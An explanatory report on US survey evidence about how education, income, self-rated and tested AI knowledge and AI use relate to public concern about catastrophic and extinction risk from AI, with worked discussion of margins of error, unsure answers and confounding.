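# How Expertise, Education, Income and AI Familiarity Relate to Judgments of Catastrophic AI Risk

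## What surveys of AI risk measure

Pollsters, universities and research groups now regularly ask people how worried they are about harm from artificial intelligence (AI), or how likely they think it is. Many questions concern everyday harms such as lost jobs. Others concern catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale, either because people use it as a weapon or because AI systems act outside human control. Existential risk is a narrower and worse category, which covers human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers have asked these questions of the general public, scientists who build AI, people who work full time on preventing AI disasters, and forecasters with unusually good records.

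Much of the interest in surveys of AI risk is in whether people with more knowledge of AI, more schooling or more money worry more or less about catastrophe. Less worry among knowledgeable people could mean that a frightened public is just badly informed, while more worry among them would make the fear seem harder to dismiss. Both inferences need care, because the result depends heavily on what the researchers counted as worry and as knowledge.

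### Concern, likelihood and salience

"Risk judgment" here means any survey answer about how bad or how likely harm from AI is. It covers concern, judged likelihood and salience, which news reports often treat as the same thing.

Concern is how worried respondents say they are, usually on a four-point scale. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on September 30, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

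The words "could potentially" cover even unlikely outcomes. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in fifty can reasonably be very concerned because so much is at stake, so strong concern does not imply a high estimate of the odds. Respondents may also have different disasters in mind. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

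Concern about catastrophe also differs from general unease about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A respondent could give that answer while thinking only of jobs, and 71% in the same survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. Wording matters even when the question is about extinction. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question did not mention AI.

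Other surveys ask people how likely an outcome is. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That figure is the share of voters who gave this answer, not a 27% chance of extinction. It doesn't show what chance each of them had in mind, since one voter may call anything above 20% likely and another may want better than even odds.

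Some researchers ask respondents for a probability estimate. Pollsters more often offer verbal answers, and the results then depend heavily on the wording. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of respondents in another poll saw a moderate risk. Many people could see a moderate risk of something they would never call likely, so this result does not mean that fear more than doubled over the summer.

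Salience is whether a respondent names a risk unprompted or ranks it among the most important. In a poll by The Argument, 27% of voters called human extinction from AI likely, but 25% of voters called it likely and still left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of voters who called extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but on these numbers a voter who thought AI would probably end humanity was hardly more likely than anyone else to rank it as a leading issue.

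The headline's "don't care" seems too strong. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who cares a good deal about extinction might still choose prices and healthcare. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs offered another explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

An open-ended question produces even lower numbers. Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (July wording; Gallup, 2026). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* data for September 2026, 1% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology", which is broader than AI. The share had not risen above 1% in any month since March. In the same September data, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named inflation or the high cost of living.

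So 73%, 27% and 6% can all describe American opinion on AI catastrophe in 2026. The first two figures are hard to compare directly because Quinnipiac interviewed adults in general, while The Argument interviewed registered voters some months earlier. The 27% and 6% are easier to compare, since the same voters answered both questions. A claim that one group "worries more" than another therefore means little unless it specifies which of these measures it uses.

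### What counts as knowing more

The phrase "people who know more" is also ambiguous. It might mean graduates, programmers, daily users of chatbots or professors of machine learning. Surveys of AI risk sort respondents by at least eight characteristics, and each one leaves out something that another captures.

| Characteristic | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal education | Highest qualification | The subject of the degree, and whether it had anything to do with AI |
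| Income | Household income, usually in bands | Whether the person's job gains or loses from AI |
| Self-rated knowledge | How much respondents say they know about AI | Whether they are right |
| Tested knowledge, or AI literacy | Score on factual questions | Familiarity with arguments about catastrophe, if the test covers only how current products work |
| Use of AI | Whether, how often and for what | Any understanding of how the tool works |
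| Technical research experience | Papers or talks on technical AI work | Whether the researcher has ever studied large-scale harm |
| Safety specialism | Work on preventing severe harm from AI | What the person already believed before choosing that work |
| Forecasting skill | Accuracy in past forecasting tournaments | Skill on events that are decades away or have no precedent |

The easiest gap to document is the one between people's self-reported and tested knowledge of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Of these, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. The researchers then asked respondents to mark 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. The average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

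Frequent use did little to close the gap between self-rated and tested knowledge. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average test score was 49%, indistinguishable from everybody else's. Researchers who define "knowing about AI" by self-rating would still count most daily users as knowledgeable. If they find that self-rated knowledge is linked to risk judgments, the link may be with confidence rather than knowledge.

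Self-ratings are also coarse. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered options from "a great deal" to "hardly anything". Respondents had to decide for themselves what "a great deal" meant, so two people who picked the same option can differ enormously in how much they know. A schoolteacher who reads the technology news may pick a higher option than an engineer aware of how much she has not read.

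Schooling and income tend to rise together, but they could matter for different reasons. Schooling might change how someone weighs an unfamiliar argument. Income might change how much a person stands to gain from AI, through shares or a well-paid job that uses it, or how easily they could cope with a disruption. A retired academic on a small pension would rank high on schooling and low on income, while a well-paid electrician who left school at 18 would rank the other way round.

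There are also different kinds of expertise. In these surveys, an AI researcher is someone who publishes or presents technical work on AI. Such a person knows how developers train and test AI systems. But whether those systems could cause a catastrophe also depends on how governments would respond, how companies behave under competition and how hard it is to make a weapon, and a career in machine learning need not teach any of that. Safety specialists directly study how AI could cause a catastrophe, but people who already think the danger is serious have more reason to enter the field. Any high concern that researchers find among these specialists would therefore partly reflect who chooses to become one.

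Superforecasters bring a third kind of skill. Researchers select them for their unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Tournament questions, typically about elections, economies or wars, must be resolved soon enough to score. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and it is an open question how far accuracy on tournament questions carries over to it.

AI researchers are so rare that a random sample of a thousand or so adults will contain few or none. Survey researchers have to find them separately, for example through conference author lists, so a comparison between "experts" and "the public" usually uses two samples recruited in different ways.

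### Samples, weights and margins of error

How a pollster recruits respondents determines how far the results apply to people who weren't surveyed. In a probability sample, the pollster invites people at random. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* defines a random sample as one in which everyone in the population has an equal chance of selection. Quinnipiac uses random digit dialing, which means it calls randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers so that it can also reach people with unlisted numbers. Other pollsters recruit a standing panel at random and then send its members online surveys.

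In an opt-in sample, respondents volunteer, usually through a company that supplies people for online surveys. The Rutgers survey used such a sample, with the company PureSpectrum filling quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region so that respondents matched the country on those traits. Nobody can calculate the chance that a given American would end up in an opt-in sample. People who sign up for online surveys may also differ from others in their comfort with technology, which could bias a survey about AI.

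Pollsters of both kinds then apply weights, which make some answers count more than others. Suppose graduates are 50% of the people who respond but 40% of all adults. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2, so graduates make up 40% of the weighted sample. In July, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) weighted its adult sample by region, gender, age, education, race, party identification and 2024 presidential vote. Rutgers also weighted by education, as well as by internet use and whether respondents live in urban, suburban or rural areas.

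Weighting can correct the share of graduates in a survey sample, but if the graduates who responded view AI differently from those who didn't, the results will still be biased. This nonresponse bias is larger in some groups than in others.

The margin of error describes a narrower problem, the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √( *D* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

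where *D* is the design effect, a penalty for weighting and other departures from a simple random draw. Pollsters normally set *p* at 50%, which gives the widest margin. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a probability-based online panel, had a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of ±3.48 points. Without the design effect the margin would have been about ±2.7. In other words, the weighted sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

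Margins of error are wider for the subgroups a survey compares than for its full sample. AP-NORC (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults, had a margin of ±2.9 points overall, but ±4.3 for its 1,066 Democrats, ±4.7 for its 669 Republicans, and ±6.6 for the 405 people in neither group. The margin for a *difference* between two groups is larger still, because it is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Democrats against Republicans it is about 6.4 points, so chance alone could account for a five-point gap. Many published polls that split results by education or income have groups of about this size.

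The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so a margin reported for an opt-in sample also assumes that weighting has corrected for nonrandom selection. The formula covers only sampling error. Gallup warns in its survey documents that question wording and practical difficulties can add other error or bias.

### From a gap to an explanation

Most published polls compare groups using crosstabs, tables that split the answers to a question by group. Crosstabs show how each group answered, but they are a poor guide to why, because groups that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

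Confounding occurs when a third factor produces a link between two others or hides a real one. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men are concerned about AI catastrophe at every level of income, and women make up 70% of the lower-income group and 30% of the higher-income group. A crosstab by income would then show concern at 54% in the lower group and 46% in the higher one, even though income makes no difference among men or among women. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of women in the two groups.

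Regression is the standard remedy. The researcher fits an equation such as

concern = *a* + *b* × income + *c* × gender + error

and the coefficient *b* estimates how concern differs between people of the same gender who have different incomes. In the invented case *b* would be zero. Real analyses add age, party, education and whatever else the survey recorded, but they can only adjust for things that somebody measured.

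Controlling for more variables does not always improve an estimate. If university exposes students to arguments about AI risk, and those arguments change their minds, exposure is part of how education affects their views. A regression that holds exposure constant removes that part of the effect and may make education appear to have no effect. Whether to control for exposure depends on the question the researcher wants to answer.

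Probability estimates are usually skewed, with most people giving low numbers and a few giving very high ones. If nine respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 25 and 90%, the mean is about 16% and the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The 90% answer alone accounts for more than half of the mean. Researchers often prefer the median for this reason, but it can hide changes among the most worried people. In this example, it would stay at 5% even if the top two answers both rose to 99%. Comparing one group's mean with another group's median is worthless.

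Even a careful regression on good data does not show which way causation runs. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, said of its results that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge." But people who already felt confident about technology may have become daily users sooner, and comparing daily users with everyone else cannot distinguish the two explanations. The same problem applies to risk judgments, since reading about AI might cause worry or result from it.

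Experiments can show the direction of causation for some of these factors. If researchers randomly choose half the respondents to read an argument about AI risk and that half answers differently, the argument is the likely cause, because random selection makes the two halves similar in other respects. Researchers can also randomly assign news stories and question wordings, but not degrees, salaries or years of experience in an AI laboratory, so the evidence on those is nearly all correlational.

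## Education, income and concern about catastrophic AI

In American polls, people with a university degree are about as likely as those without one to be very concerned about AI. The two groups differ more in their milder answers, and which group is more concerned depends on the harm. In 2026, degree holders were more likely to be concerned about AI in general and about AI creating weapons, but no more likely, and possibly less likely, to be concerned about extinction. High earners are clearly more enthusiastic about AI than low earners, but the evidence that they worry less is much weaker.

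Almost all of this evidence comes from crosstabs. Many of the gaps between groups are small, and some depend on how the analyst treats people who say they are not sure.

### Concern about AI in general

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 US adults separately how concerned and how excited they were about AI. Neither question named a harm, so the results are background and do not measure concern about catastrophe.

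| Answer | Four-year degree | No four-year degree |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 39% | 38% |
| Somewhat concerned | 47% | 39% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 86% | 77% |
| Very or somewhat excited | 43% | 31% |

About the same share of each group expressed strong concern. Degree holders were nine percentage points more likely to express at least some concern, almost entirely because more of them chose "somewhat". If they made up 40% to 50% of the people interviewed, the margin of error on that difference would be about five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

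Degree holders were also more excited, by 12 points. Many people were both concerned and excited, so quoting only one of these figures would be misleading about how education relates to attitudes to AI. Since 86% of degree holders were concerned and 43% were excited, at least 29% were both (86 + 43 − 100). The same calculation for people without degrees gives a minimum of only 8%. People with degrees also rated their own knowledge of AI higher, and they may have more opinions about it of every kind.

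The results differ a little when respondents have to choose between excitement and concern. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a June online poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a US group that advocates AI regulation. Asked whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, 57% of degree holders and 55% of others chose concern. But only 30% of degree holders were "mostly concerned", the strongest option, compared with 36% of others. Degree holders were also more likely to choose excitement (22%, compared with 16% of others).

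YouGov's *AI* (2026) found a similar split when it asked people how they felt about advances in AI. In this online poll of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted between March 31 and April 2, respondents could choose as many words as they liked from a list. Similar shares of people with and without degrees chose "concerned" (45% and 48%, respectively). People with degrees were much more likely to choose "curious" (40% to 26%) and less likely to choose "scared" (18% to 26%).

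### Losing control of AI

AIPI also asked about a risk much closer to catastrophe. Respondents could agree, disagree or say they were not sure that the growing power of AI brings "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure to address it.

| Answer | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 86% | 82% |
| Disagree | 7% | 6% |
| Not sure | 7% | 11% |
| Agree, leaving out "not sure" | 92.5% | 93.2% |

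Taken at face value, the top row means that educated voters are slightly more worried about losing control of AI. The sample had 320 degree holders and 687 others. For two simple random samples of that size, the 95% margin on the difference would be

1.96 × √( 0.86 × 0.14 / 320 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 687 ) ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8 points, which is already more than the observed four. Weighting makes it wider. AIPI reports an overall margin of 4.2 points, where a simple random sample of 1,007 would have about 3.1, so its weights inflate the error by a factor of roughly 1.36. If the same factor applies to the subgroups, the margin on the difference is about 6.5 points.

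The gap in agreement might be noise from sampling error, but "not sure" answers could produce such a gap even in a perfect sample. Among degree holders, 93% gave an opinion and 86% agreed, so 92.5% of those with an opinion agreed. Among people without a degree, 88% gave an opinion and 82% agreed, which makes the rate 93.2%. These rates are practically the same, since a 0.7-point difference is too small to interpret when the original percentages were rounded to whole numbers.

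Leaving out the "not sure" answers makes sense if those respondents had no view, since the comparison is then between people who do. If "not sure" was a considered middle position, leaving it out discards information. Calculating the range of possible results avoids having to decide between these readings. If AIPI had pressed the unsure respondents and all of them had agreed, agreement would have reached 93% in both groups. If all had disagreed, it would have stayed at 86% and 82%. A large education gap would require unsure graduates to lean one way and unsure non-graduates the other.

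Not every gap in AIPI's poll disappears when unsure answers are excluded. 80% of degree holders and 66% of others favored a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI systems before release. Without the unsure answers, the figures are about 90% and 81%, still a larger difference than chance would usually produce. But this question is about policy, and someone can support testing because they fear disaster or because testing seems sensible for any new product.

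The statement about losing control also combines a claim about danger with a claim about Congress, so a voter who fears losing control of AI but wants Congress to stay out of it has no accurate answer. AIPI labels its comparison group "No College", but 57% of the people in it had attended some college or held an associate's degree.

The contrast might be larger between graduates and people who never went past high school, though for excitement about AI the main difference seems to be between graduates and everyone else. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), conducted among 1,519 adults in early September 2025, found that 39% of people with a high school education or less were excited about what AI could bring to their lives, compared with 40% of people with some college or a two-year degree and 49% of graduates.

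### Extinction

YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. The relationship between education and concern was the reverse of the one in Quinnipiac's poll, which asked about general concern about AI.

| Answer | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 14% | 20% |
| Somewhat concerned | 29% | 26% |
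| Not very concerned | 27% | 19% |
| Not at all concerned | 21% | 13% |
| Not sure | 10% | 22% |

The top two rows add up to 43% for degree holders and 46% for others, a gap well within its margin of error of about eight points. The groups differ more at the other end of the scale, where 48% of degree holders said they were not very or not at all concerned, compared with 32% of people without degrees. That 16-point gap is about twice its margin of error.

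The two findings are compatible because more than a fifth of the people without degrees were not sure. If the unsure are left out, as in the AIPI example, about 59% of people without degrees were concerned, compared with 47% of those with degrees. In both polls, people without degrees were more likely to be unsure, so leaving out the unsure raises their share of agreement or concern by more. This closes the gap in AIPI's poll, where their share was lower to begin with, but widens it in YouGov's, where their share was already slightly higher.

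The weight to give the 12-point gap depends on what the unsure respondents thought. The share of worried people is between 46% and 68% among those without degrees and between 43% and 53% among those with them, depending on whether all the unsure respondents are counted as unconcerned or as concerned. These ranges overlap, so the poll does not prove that people without degrees are more concerned. It is good evidence for the slightly different claim that graduates are more willing to dismiss the risk of extinction.

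A larger YouGov poll, *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), found a smaller difference by education. In February and early March, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about "a technology", without naming AI, and 41% were concerned both among people with degrees and among those without. People without degrees were again slightly more likely to be very concerned (16% against 12%), but the gap in overall concern is under three points when unsure answers are excluded.

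The results of the two YouGov polls differ mostly among people without degrees. When the question was about "a technology", 44% of them were unconcerned, compared with 32% when it was about AI. Among degree holders, the shares were 49% and 48%. Mentioning AI may worry people without degrees more than degree holders, but the polls were a month apart and used different samples, so this is only weak evidence.

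In the technology poll, 65% of degree holders and 66% of others said that a technology was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. This similarity offers little support for the explanation that graduates worry less about extinction because they doubt that machines will ever outthink people.

### The kind of harm matters

The April YouGov poll is especially useful for comparing the education gap across harms because it asked about 15 other possible results of AI on the same answer scale. Each respondent saw a random ten.

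| Possible result of AI | Concerned, degree | Concerned, no degree | Not sure, degree | Not sure, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping criminal activity | 82% | 61% | 8% | 24% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 83% | 69% | 8% | 19% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 79% | 69% | 9% | 15% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 76% | 76% | 6% | 10% |
| End of the human race | 43% | 46% | 10% | 22% |

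In this table, degree holders were more concerned than people without degrees about crime, corporate power and weapons, equally concerned about jobs, and slightly less concerned about extinction. Whether more educated people worry more or less about AI therefore depends on the risk.

Unsure answers again account for some of the pattern. Of the harms in the table, weapons comes closest to a catastrophe caused by human misuse. Excluding unsure answers reduces degree holders' lead on that item from ten points to about six, which could be due to chance. On crime, their lead falls from 21 points to nine, which is less likely to be due to chance. For extinction, excluding these answers has the opposite effect, as before.

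The share of people who were very concerned differed less by education for some of these harms. On crime, it was 39% among both degree holders and others, and on weapons it was 43% among degree holders and 45% among others. Graduates were more likely to be concerned about these topics mostly because more of them were moderately concerned, as in Quinnipiac's general question.

People with more schooling may worry more about criminals using AI than about AI ending humanity because they find the first easier to picture. Alternatively, they may feel that an educated person shouldn't believe in AI-caused extinction. The crosstabs fit both explanations about equally well. They are evidence against the idea that education makes people calmer about AI in general, since that should also have reduced concern about weapons and crime.

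### Income

Commenting on an April 2025 poll, the computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal said that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans saw it as a benefit (Quinnipiac University, 2025). The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 supports his claim about higher-income Americans better than his claim about lower-income Americans.

| Household income | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
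|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 40% | 79% | 29% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 39% | 84% | 35% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 39% | 83% | 36% |
| Over $200,000 | 31% | 76% | 52% |

Excitement rises with income, with a jump at the top. Strong concern barely changes until $200,000, then drops by eight points. That drop could be real, but few Americans have incomes that high. If they made up a tenth of the sample, or about 140 people, the margin of error on the difference between them and everyone else would be around ten points, which is larger than the drop in concern but smaller than the gap in excitement.

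The April YouGov poll gives Jaiswal's "threat" a little more support. In that poll, 47% of people with family incomes under $50,000 expected AI's effects on society to be negative, compared with 37% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The gap was twice as large for positive effects, which 24% of the lower-income group and 44% of the higher-income group expected.

In a Verasight survey, people in the two higher of four income groups were more likely to say they felt anxious about the rise of AI, and less likely to give a neutral answer. From the lowest income group to the highest, 45%, 49%, 57% and 55% agreed that they felt anxious, while the share who disagreed stayed between 21% and 23%. The neutral share was 35% in the lowest group, but 21% and 24% in the two highest. Among people who either agreed or disagreed, the share who felt anxious was nearly flat across the four groups, at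 68%, 68%, 71% and 71%.

So income and education have a similar side effect on survey results. People with more of either are less likely to answer "neutral" or "not sure", and this can look like a difference in worry. (It may reflect a real difference in how much they have thought about AI, but that is another matter.)

People with higher incomes tended to be less concerned about extinction. In the April YouGov poll, 49% of the lowest income group were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 44% of the middle group and 43% of the highest. The six-point difference between the lowest and highest groups is smaller than its margin of error of about ten points. As with education, the groups differed more in the share who were unconcerned, which was 32% in the lowest group and 46% in the highest. In the earlier YouGov poll about "a technology", the concerned shares were 43%,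 40% and 41%, which is no meaningful difference by income.

These income figures leave out more than a tenth of respondents. In the April poll, the three income groups include 969 of the 1,098 people who answered the extinction question. People who don't give their income may differ from those who do, and a crosstab by income can't correct for that.

In the same April poll, concern about AI creating harmful weapons rose with income, from 68% in the lowest income group to 78% in the highest, while concern about extinction fell. Part of this rise, too, comes from fewer unsure answers.

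High earners also chose robots or AI most often when YouGov asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The shares were 15% in the lowest income group, 16% in the middle group and 21% in the highest, and the spread is again within sampling error. Choosing AI does not require much concern, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still consider AI one of its likelier causes.

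### Other differences between the groups

A rough calculation from AIPI's tables suggests that gender could account for nearly half of the gap in concern between degree holders and other people. Women made up 44% of the degree holders in the weighted sample but 57% of the others, and 44% of women were "mostly concerned" about AI, compared with 23% of men. If that 21-point gender gap is the same at both levels of education, the different shares of women would produce a gap of about 2.7 points (0.13 × 21) between the two education groups, even if education had no effect. The observed gap was six points.

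The same calculation makes no difference for the item on losing control, where 84% of men and 83% of women agreed. Gender also cannot explain much of the concern about extinction in the April YouGov poll, since 45% of men and 46% of women were concerned.

Race is more likely to explain part of the education gap in concern about extinction. In that poll, 14% of white respondents were very concerned, compared with 25% of Black and 27% of Hispanic respondents. If the combined Black and Hispanic share were ten percentage points higher among people without degrees than among those with them, that would account for a little over one point of the six-point education gap in strong concern. This matters because the gap is only just outside its margin of error. Party could have the opposite effect, because Democrats were more concerned than Republicans and are slightly more common among degree holders.

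These rough calculations look at one factor at a time, so they can't separate education from income. A well-paid graduate appears in the high column of both crosstabs, so a gap by income may really be a gap by education, or the reverse. Separating the two requires a regression or a table that splits people by both education and income.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examined a related question, support for developing AI, using a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Support was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with a high school education or less. It was 59% in households earning over $100,000 and 33% in those earning under $30,000. These differences remained in a regression that accounted for other characteristics.

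Those gaps are much bigger than most of the ones in the 2026 polls. One reason is that Zhang and Dafoe compared the two ends of the scale, whereas recent pollsters often put everyone without a degree into one group. The more important reason is probably that they asked about support for developing AI, which is closer to excitement than to fear, and some of the clearest differences in the 2026 polls are also in excitement. The regression is therefore decent evidence that education and income are each independently associated with enthusiasm for AI. It does not establish that either is associated with judgments of catastrophic risk, and the survey predates ChatGPT by more than four years.

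### Size, direction and consistency

Results differ more between polls that ask different questions than between education or income groups. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, 28 points more than the 45% who were concerned about extinction in YouGov's April poll. The two polls differ in wording, method and date, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. The largest education gap on extinction was 16 points, in the share of people who were unconcerned. All of these polls sampled Americans, and education and income may relate to concern differently in countries where AI has a different reputation.

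The firmest result on education is that graduates and non-graduates are about equally likely to be strongly concerned about AI in general, while graduates are somewhat more likely to be moderately concerned. There is no reliable difference in concern about losing control of AI. Graduates were less concerned about extinction in the poll that named AI, by three or twelve points depending on how unsure answers are treated, but no less concerned overall in the poll that didn't. A modest gap is plausible, but two surveys from one opt-in panel aren't enough to establish it.

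Enthusiasm for AI rises consistently with income, by 23 points from the bottom to the top of Quinnipiac's income scale. Concern does not rise or fall steadily. Strong concern drops above $200,000, but that result comes from one small group in one poll. The evidence that richer people worry less about extinction is weaker than the evidence of a link with education, which is itself not strong.

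## Self-rated knowledge, tested knowledge and use of AI

Americans who say they know a great deal about AI are more likely than others to be very concerned about it. But when marketing researchers tested people's knowledge of AI, those with higher scores were slightly less afraid of it. Both results can be true because people's ratings of their own knowledge correlate only very weakly with their test scores. Frequent users of AI are more optimistic about it than non-users. People who have worked in technology worry about extinction about as much as everyone else.

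Most of this evidence is about attitudes to AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes and found that the empirical studies barely covered artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). A link between knowledge and trust in chatbots, for example, may not carry over to fear of catastrophe.

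### Self-rated knowledge

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults in March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI, and 14% said a great deal, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The poll also broke down responses to its general questions on concern and excitement by self-rated knowledge.

| Self-rated knowledge | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not concerned at all | Very excited | Not excited at all |
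|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 10% | 12% | 36% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 5% | 7% | 24% |
| Just some | 35% | 83% | 7% | 4% | 28% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 15% | 3% | 54% |

The share of people who are "very concerned" rises with each level of self-rated knowledge, from 31% to 50%, but the share who are at least "somewhat concerned" does not. Among people who claim at least some knowledge, the direction of the relationship depends on which answers count as concern. Those who claim more knowledge are more likely to be "very concerned" (35%, 39%, 50%) and slightly less likely to be at least "somewhat concerned" (83%, 83%, 79%). The four-point drop is well within sampling error, but a writer could still cite it as evidence that knowledge reduces concern.

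People who claim a great deal of knowledge are no more concerned on average than those who claim a good amount, but their answers are more spread out, with more people at both ends of the concern and excitement scales. When answers are scored from 4 for "very concerned" down to 1 for "not concerned at all", leaving out people with no answer, average concern is 3.19 in both of these groups, 3.13 among those who claim "just some" knowledge and 2.90 among those who claim "hardly anything".

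The crosstab is consistent with at least two explanations. People who follow AI closely may form firmer opinions about it, some hopeful and some fearful. Or some respondents may tend to choose the ends of scales, so that a person who picks "a great deal" for one question is more likely to pick "very" or "not at all" for the next.

People who say they know hardly anything about AI are the most likely to be not at all excited about it and also the most likely to be not at all concerned, which looks more like indifference than calm.

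The top group contains only about 200 people. The gap in strong concern between the top and bottom groups is 19 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points after allowing for Quinnipiac's weighting, so it is probably real. The 11-point gap between "a great deal" and "a good amount" is about as large as its margin of error.

Age is unlikely to explain much of the 19-point gap. Although 22% of Gen Z and 3% of the oldest generation claim a great deal of knowledge, strong concern hardly varies with age (between 35% and 39% in every generation except the oldest, at 31%). It doesn't vary with education either. Women rate their knowledge lower than men do and worry more, which should shrink the gap. Party may explain a little of it, since only 9% of Republicans claim a great deal of knowledge, compared with 15% of both Democrats and independents, and Republicans are much less likely to be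 very concerned. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, this would account for two or three of the 19 points.

### Testing what people know

A test of AI knowledge resembles a school exam, though researchers check the better ones more thoroughly. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, cut them to 107, and gave those to 514 German-speaking adults from an online panel. They asked participants not to look anything up and used software to detect switching between browser tabs. They kept the 51 multiple-choice questions that worked best. These cover how AI works; how to apply, recognize, create and evaluate it; its ethics; and generative AI (systems that produce text or images).

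To decide which questions worked, the researchers fitted a model of the chance that a given person answers a given question correctly:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability, with 0 as the average, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong from weak participants, and *c* is the chance that somebody with no knowledge guesses right. These values imply that an average participant has a 94% chance of answering the easiest question in the final test correctly and about a 28% chance on the hardest, where pure guessing would succeed 23% of the time. A good test needs questions across this range, because a question that everyone gets right can't be used to tell who knows more.

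Scores rose moderately with education (the rank correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship). Participants with a degree averaged 31.0 points and those without averaged 26.9. Scores varied enough within each group that a randomly chosen graduate would outscore a randomly chosen non-graduate about 65% of the time. Participants with a background in computer science or data science also did better, by a little under half a standard deviation (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). Education and even a technical background are therefore poor substitutes for testing people's knowledge directly. The sample was young and 38% were students, so the figures might differ among adults in general.

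Markus and colleagues also had participants rate their own AI skills on a ten-item questionnaire. The correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Other samples show a similar result, though the evidence is narrow. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that measured self-rated and tested knowledge in the same people. The correlations were 0.21, 0.04 and 0.05, and the pooled estimate was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies came from one research program and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest, with 2,131 people, had 77% of the weight in the pooled estimate, and its published correlation and significance level don't match its sample size. In a separate study of 288 teachers, correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. A weak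 positive link is plausible, but these studies don't justify using one measure in place of the other.

Verí describes a 20-question test of generative AI knowledge. Students' scores on the test were a better predictor of how well they did on tasks with an AI system than their self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT.

The weak link limits what anyone can conclude from Quinnipiac's table. Suppose self-rated knowledge correlates with tested knowledge at *r*₁ and with concern at *r*₂. The correlation between tested knowledge and concern must then lie in the range

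*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

Scoring Quinnipiac's two questions from 1 to 4 gives an *r*₂ of about 0.10. Even with the highest of Verí's three values for *r*₁, 0.21, the range runs from −0.95 to 0.99. In other words, the poll is compatible with nearly any relationship between what people actually know and how concerned they are. (Quinnipiac asked a single question about knowledge, which may track test scores better or worse than a ten-item questionnaire does.)

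### Tested knowledge, enthusiasm and fear

The best-known research on tested knowledge is about willingness to use AI. In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, mostly found that people who know more about AI want to use it less. They had first asked four groups of people to guess the relationship, and between 64% and 74% of each group expected people who know more to want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

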